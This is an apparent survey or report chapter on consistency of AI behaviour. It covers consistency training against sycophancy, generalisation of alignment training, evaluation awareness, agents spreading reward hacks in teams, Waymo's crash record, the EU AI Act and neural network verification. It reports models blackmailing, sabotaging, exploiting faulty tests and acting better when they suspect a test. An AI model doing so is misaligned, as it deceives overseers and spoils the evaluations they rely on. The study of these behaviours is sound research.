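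The losses explain this result. They are lowest when the model ignores the cue completely, and the target is the model's own clean answer even when that answer is wrong and the user is right. Gemma's target differed from the suggestion on 144 of the 239 training questions where the suggestion was correct.

Whether this is a fault depends on how often users' suggestions are right. If they are right no more often than chance, a model should ignore all of them, and it loses nothing by ignoring the correct ones. But if a pharmacist asks a model to check a dose and says what it should be, the pharmacist's opinion is evidence. Cherep and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's response to how useful a cue is. Consistency training cannot do this, because someone decides in advance that the cue is useless.

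Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective by using the correct answers. When the suggestion was right and the model's answer to the clean prompt was wrong, they replaced the target with the right answer. They dropped the other questions the model had answered wrong. The model then followed correct suggestions more often than with standard BCT, but it also resisted wrong ones less. They point to a different approach by Qian Wang and others, who used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers instead of agreement with the clean prompt. Those models kept their performance when the cue was right.

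The methods' effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When it came first, as in training, each of the four methods removed at least 80% of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. When it came after the answer options, ACT and the attention method removed only 14% to 28%. When it came at the end of the prompt, those two removed less than 10%, and BCT made Llama follow wrong suggestions more often. Training BCT with suggestions in four positions made it work at the end too, but halved its effect on Llama when the suggestion came first.

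RMCT depended least on position in Llama. In Gemma, some of its apparent success came from a tendency to answer D, which the trained model did on 54% of clean questions. A model that always answers D will appear to resist every suggestion of A, B or C.

Earlier work had found that cues influence a model's answer mainly through a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cue's influence, but what remained still acted mainly through the same heads.

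The models were small and answered with a single letter, and several comparisons were not planned in advance. But all four methods lost selectivity on both models, so the problem probably lies in their shared objective rather than in the details of any one method.

### Conduct in unlike situations

Developers want models to stay consistent under small changes, such as moving a suggestion from the top of a prompt to the bottom. They also want good conduct to carry over to situations that have little in common with the training examples, which is the broadest demand for consistency. Anthropic studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent has a strong goal and sees an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail or sabotage.

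*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across three tests that tempted it to do so. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then regenerated the examples with extra instructions encouraging the model to reason about its ethical obligations, and deleted those instructions before training. Like BCT, this trains a model to respond to one prompt as it would to another. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct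 harder to detect without making it much rarer.

A very different set of examples worked better, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer without acting itself. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as with 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas, and it also did best in an older version of the audits. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct rose to 19%.

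Training on a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to teach the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself. Their results are consistent with this but do not show that teaching the reasons caused the improvement, because rewriting an answer can improve much else besides its stated reasons. They say they cannot fully explain why some of the methods work.

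Their experiments also include two matched comparisons. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI another name than when it was called Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

Examples of good conduct do not determine how a model will behave in other situations, because many different rules can fit the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by giving models different documents about their intended values and then training them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had seen.

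Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that training does not yet usually generalise as well as it did in the results with advice and stories, even at the company that reported them. The findings are compatible, because those results show that some training data carry over better than others on particular tests.

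### Why a lower average is not a guarantee

A model that agrees with fewer wrong suggestions after training has improved on average across the cues in the test, but not necessarily on each one. Suppose 90% of the test prompts put the user's opinion before the answer options and 10% put it after them. If training cuts agreement from 50% to 5% when the opinion comes first and leaves it at 50% when it comes last, the average falls from 50% to 9.5%, but users who state their opinion last get no benefit. Some cues can even gain influence while the average improves, as the cue with a planted earlier answer did in GPT OSS.

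More testing reduces this problem but does not remove it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and says that how well measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Kutasov and colleagues similarly decline to call Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate of misconduct on their dilemmas a guarantee.

Any such result also applies only to the weights the researchers tested. After Gupta and colleagues gave their trained models 125 more steps of ordinary, harmless training, all the models followed wrong suggestions more often. The untrained models did too, so much of the change was probably a general effect of the extra training.

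Even if the loss reached its minimum on every training pair, the model would treat the two prompts in each pair alike, but the training procedure does not limit how it responds to other prompts. Developers can train some networks with numerical inputs so that a verifier can prove a property for every input in a stated set, but researchers have no such set for prompts in ordinary language.

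## Behaviour in new situations and in service

Developers test a model in a sample of situations and assume that it will behave the same way in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently in tests than it does with users.

### Recognising a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. Joe Needham and colleagues first measured it systematically in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026)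 reports that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

Li and colleagues ran a similar measurement on 12 newer models with 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best. These scores depend heavily on the materials. The same question can get good answers from one model and near-chance answers from another, and every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models.

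*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI could take from its own traffic. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

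A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is in one. In tests of its alignment, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how others would check its work in 62% to 76% of all test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion of a test, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model doesn't voice. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence that awareness of a test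 shaped a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model can recognise a test without harm if it then behaves as it would have anyway. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

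Running the same task with and without a notice that it is a test can show whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offers a tempting way to cheat and added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

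Other results in the same post also suggest that some of Fable 5.2's apparent improvement over Claude Opus 5.5 may come from recognising traps. Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

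Developers can also intervene inside the network. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the company suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but most other behaviour changed little. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may be part of how the model detects misuse attempts, in which case the suspicion would protect real users too.

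No single correction for test awareness would let test results predict a model's behaviour in service. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing this awareness shifted different models' behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that in tests for covert rule-breaking, models that reasoned about being tested broke the rules less often, and removing that reasoning could make them break the rules more often. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

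A little arithmetic shows why the problem is serious. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *m*₁ its rate of misconduct when it believes it is in a test, and *m*₀ its rate when it believes the situation is real. The tests will then show a rate of

$$r_{\text{test}} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It never misbehaves when it takes a conversation for a test, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Its rate of misbehaviour is then 0.1% in tests and 9.5% in use. Running a hundred times as many tests would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it took a conversation for a test, the rate in tests would match the rate in use, however many tests it recognised.

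The same reasoning applies to measurements of consistency. Many matched questions look like exam questions, and a model that answers such questions more carefully will have a lower flip rate in the laboratory than with customers.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then count the misconduct in these replies. On all three of the study's measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in these tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

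They used the method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct by GPT-5.4, fixing the predictions before they looked at the real rates, and also applied it to earlier releases. For kinds of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that allowed a comparison, it was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2.

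Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay system and the real service, which engineers may be able to remove. Other limits will be harder to overcome. Replayed conversations are from the past, and users may ask a more capable model for different things. Some risks don't arise in ordinary traffic, so there are no conversations to replay. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

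### The company of other agents

Most tests examine one model working alone, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how this affects whether agents follow rules, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

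Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned that wrong answer.

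When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check had labelled submissions "accepted" if their code passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The weights and the rule were the same in both cases.

Agents were influenced by whether a cheat was labelled as accepted, as well as by the example itself. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, so acceptance works partly as permission. The example also shows agents how to cheat, which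 probably explains why they copied even rejected cheats.

Some of this is a sensible reading of the evidence. An employee who sees management approve a forbidden shortcut may conclude that the rule no longer applies. But an automatic check that compares outputs has no authority to suspend a rule, and 81% of the main model's agents still cheated when a note was added that the test was known to be faulty.

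After solving one problem with an accepted cheat in view, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem, where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself. Vaid also placed one persistently cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

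Warnings helped if they came early enough. When an honest agent pointed out the fault and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the example had no label, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it.

About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The size of the effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but that result should not be generalised too far, because the same model cheated about 30% of the time on peralice's traps. GPT-5.2 recognised impossible coding problems as tests almost every time, so Vaid's agents may also have suspected they were being tested, and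 nobody knows how that affected them.

A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore measure a cheating rate of 7%, then see a rate close to 94% when the agents work in a team. This gap is larger than most of those caused by rewording a question, and it can appear even when the question stays the same. Training does not reliably prevent such gaps, because good conduct carries over unevenly to unfamiliar situations.

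### Waymo's driving record

Some learned systems have been in service long enough to have a public record. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

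These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. Chance cannot explain this difference. The comparison could still mislead if the human figures came from harder driving. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page used human crash rates for surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

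The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety conducted an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers across four markets. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, so the average was a poor guide to its safety there.

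Crash rates also leave out mistakes that hurt nobody. In November 2026, Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the episode adds nothing to the injury count, although the cars handled an unusual situation badly. The episode also shows a drawback of consistency. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same layout of cones, while a line of human drivers would probably include some who understood the signs.

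### What a record without failures can show

Even a perfect record puts only a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

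After *n* trials without failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The insurer's figure of 0.1% after 3,000 clean pairs came from this rule.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. RAND's report gives 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

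Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles has almost reached that distance, which is enough only if there are no deaths. A single death raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's record supports much firmer conclusions about injuries than about deaths because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

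The calculation assumes that nothing important changes. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini says that both the system and the way people use it must stay the same, including the environment and the pattern of driving. A software update violates this assumption, and so does a move from city streets to freeways. Strictly, the count then starts again from zero. Engineers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but they need knowledge of the system, because mileage alone is not enough to establish this. Statistical certificates depend on a similar assumption, unless their designers can correct for the change.

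The miles are also unlikely to be independent trials. A million miles on the same few streets test a system in fewer situations than a million miles spread across a continent, so the effective number of trials may be much smaller than the number of miles.

Trials accumulate faster for language models than for cars, but language models also have far more chances to fail. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, and a clean result would show only that the rate is below 3 in a million. At that limit, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could still fail 300 times a day. Conditions also change. Rates of misconduct often varied more within the life of a single GPT-5-series model than between one model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI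 was adjusting the system prompt and other settings.

### The European requirement of consistent performance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". High-risk uses include hiring, credit and law enforcement.

The requirement does not apply yet. Amendments adopted this year postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as the law firm COBALT explains. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus*.

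Companies will have to use technical documentation and a conformity assessment to show that they comply, and the Act lets providers of most stand-alone systems carry out the assessment themselves. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and monitor the system after sale. The Act does not specify how consistent a system must be. It leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, and a system that meets the standards covering a requirement is presumed to meet that requirement. The standards were late, so the European Commission's original proposal, described in Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), would have made the starting date depend on whether they or other official guidance were ready.

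The wording also allows a system that is consistent only on average. A credit model that judges 90% of applicants correctly every year has consistent accuracy, even if rewording an application sometimes reverses the decision. Article 15 separately requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which might cover such reversals, but it sets no maximum rate for them and prescribes no test for measuring that rate.

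## How a proof about a neural network is computed

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It can cover every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, whereas even a long service record covers only the inputs the system has received.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to show that no input in X gives an output in S:

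$$\forall x \in X:\quad N(x) \notin S$$

This restates the specification (Φ, Ψ), where X is the set of inputs that satisfy Φ and S is the set of outputs that violate Ψ. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies in S), or run out of time. For local robustness, X contains every image within distance ε of a given one, and S contains every output that gives the highest value to a different label.

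The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five numbers as input and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

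Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a wrong output between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down properties to prove. One is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft (the intruder) is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The table gives the set X for this property.

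| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | 177.6° to 180° |
| Drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The forbidden set S contains every output in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

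### A network small enough to check by hand

Each neuron in the hidden layers of these networks passes its weighted sum through a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of 0 and its input:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A neuron is therefore off when its sum is negative and on, passing the sum through unchanged, when it is positive. If every neuron stayed in one state, the network would be a single linear formula, and finding its largest value over a range would be easy. The difficulty comes from undecided neurons, which are on for some inputs in X and off for others.

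Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. This network is small enough to check by hand. The output y is 0 while x is negative, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5 because the second neuron cancels any further increase. A network of 300 neurons is too large to check this way, so a verifier instead computes an upper bound, a number that y cannot exceed. If that bound is 0.6 or less, the claim is proved.

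### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and works forward through the network, computing a range for every neuron. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between l and u:

$$\text{lower} = W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b, \qquad \text{upper} = W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

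Here W⁺ keeps the positive weights and replaces the others with 0, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. A negative weight makes the output fall as the input rises, so the upper bound multiplies that weight by the lower end of the input's range. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output ranges from the ReLU of the lower bound to the ReLU of the upper bound.

In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's input, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The output y is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1, which is a correct bound but does not prove the claim.

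The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer.

### Straight-line bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the connection between neurons by using straight lines in place of fixed numbers. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then

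$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. A neuron that is always on or always off over the range needs no approximation, because its graph there is a straight line.

For the first neuron in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. The second neuron's output is subtracted in the formula for y, so an upper bound on y requires a lower bound on that neuron, which is α(x − 0.5). Together they give

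$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha\,(x-0.5)$$

With α = 0, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1, so the bound is no better than before. With α = 1, it is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1.5, which is worse. With α = 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75 for every x.

In a large network, the verifier must choose a slope for every undecided neuron. *Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper on speeding up verification, describes how to tighten the bounds with quick gradient steps, which are small changes to the slopes in the direction that improves the bound. Developers train networks in much the same way, but here the weights stay fixed and only the slopes change. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can leave the bound loose but cannot produce a false proof.

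In the example, 0.75 is still above 0.6, and even using all of these lines at once would not lower it. At x = 0.5, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 from the first neuron, whose actual output is 0.5. Any method that bounds each neuron separately with straight lines has this limit, which Shmuel and Katz (2026) call the convex relaxation barrier in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

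A verifier can get past the barrier by bounding several neurons together. ReLU never rises faster than its input, and the inputs of the two neurons always differ by 0.5, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.5. This joint bound alone proves the claim. Finding joint bounds for every group of neurons in a large network takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons that seem likely to matter. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, adding this step to an existing verifier let it solve 49% more problems in 17% less time.

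### Splitting the problem into cases

The more common remedy is branch and bound, in which the verifier divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. In the example, it can split at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on.

If x lies between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and y is exactly 0.

If x lies between 0 and 1, the first neuron is on, so ReLU(x) is exactly x. The second neuron is still undecided, but a lower line with slope 1 now gives

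$$y \;\le\; x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$$

One of the two cases must hold, so y never exceeds 0.5. This is below 0.6 and completes the proof.

A proof that uses looser bounds needs more cases. On the range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 1. It can prove the claim with five pieces: −1 to 0.6, then 0.6 to 0.7, and so on up to 1. The interval bound on each piece is 0.6. There is therefore a tradeoff between the time a verifier takes to compute better bounds and the time it takes to check more cases.

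The verifier also has to choose what to split. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving each input range gives 2⁵ = 32 pieces. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give a number of pieces with 925 digits. For large networks, verifiers usually split on the state of a neuron instead. PyRAT, a tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

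In the worst case, splitting on neurons requires checking every on/off combination of the undecided neurons. There can be up to 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

Most problems need far fewer cases than the worst-case number. The example has two undecided neurons and so four combinations, but one is impossible because the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on. The proof needed only one split because the bound was good enough before the verifier settled the second neuron. Each split also narrows the ranges of later neurons and may settle some of them without further work.

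Modern verifiers gain most of their speed by handling many cases at once. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, came first in this year's competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It computes straight-line bounds for a region, splits the region if the result is inconclusive, and repeats. According to a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a GPU.

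A condition such as "this neuron is on" is easy to use when it cuts the input range, as it did at x = 0, but for a neuron deep inside the network it corresponds to a complicated region of inputs. Earlier tools dealt with this by solving a separate optimisation problem for every case. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the condition into the calculation of the bounds, with an adjustable number for each split neuron, and is up to a thousand times faster.

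### Handing the problem to a solver

A verifier can translate a network into a system of equations and inequalities that an existing general-purpose program can solve. The simplest translation is a linear program, which allows only linear conditions. It can contain the straight-line bounds but not the ReLU itself, so it gives 0.75 in the example.

A mixed-integer program can represent the network exactly, because some of its variables may take only the values 0 and 1. For a neuron with input z and output r, one such variable b and a very large number M are enough:

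$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le M b, \qquad r \le z + M(1-b)$$

If b = 1, the second and fourth conditions force r to equal z. If b = 0, the first and third force r to be 0. A solver that maximises y under these conditions finds the true maximum of 0.5, but it may have to try both values of b for every undecided neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues' report, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming, but only for smaller networks.

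Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues invented for ACAS Xu, delays splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, which starts from a trial solution and repairs violated conditions one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It repairs these inconsistencies and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. Once it had split on about 10% of the neurons, the tighter ranges often settled the rest.

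Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers found no answers, two found two each, and the best found three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Interval and straight-line bounds are sound because the real output never falls outside them. A verifier that uses only these bounds either proves the property or answers "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that such a verifier never returns "verified" for a property that does not hold.

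Soundness alone is a low standard, because a program that always answered "unknown" would meet it. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. Interval bounds without splitting are incomplete, since they could settle neither the true claim that y stays below 0.6 nor the false claim that y stays below 0.4. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, each case is a linear problem that a solver can decide exactly. It would eventually disprove the false claim by finding a counterexample such as x = 0.5.

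A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. In practice, every verifier has a time limit, so a complete method can return "unknown" after ten minutes, just as an incomplete one can. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

A program can also lack the guarantees proved for its algorithm. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound and complete with exact arithmetic, but their program rounded numbers for speed. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, although they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. In contrast, PyRAT computes bounds that account for rounding.

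A proof can also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network, because most verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while a real chip rounds. Rounding matters only when an output lies very close to the forbidden set. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues checked each reported counterexample by running the network on one fixed version of the software. They note that a counterexample very near the boundary could still be valid on one system and invalid on another.

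### Proofs for the aircraft networks

The property about an intruder straight ahead applied to 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 in just under eight hours. This took 52,080 case splits, or about 1,240 per network. In the worst case, each network could have required checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

Other properties took longer to check or failed. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks after more than 1.5 million splits and ran out of time on the other four. A related property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score in such a situation, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice,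 so the fault was in the specification. Another counterexample exposed a real error, where one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

Some of these proofs are guarantees of consistency. For one network, Reluplex proved that the advice is "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, within stated ranges. These ranges contain infinitely many situations, and the network gives the same advice in all of them.

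However, a proof covers only the specified properties. The property about an intruder straight ahead rules out "clear of conflict" but does not specify which turn is correct. At the speeds in the table, the two aircraft are less than a second apart, so any turn may be too late. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

Larger sets of inputs are harder to verify because they leave more neurons undecided. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary points. For one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.01, and about four hours to prove it for a distance of 0.1.

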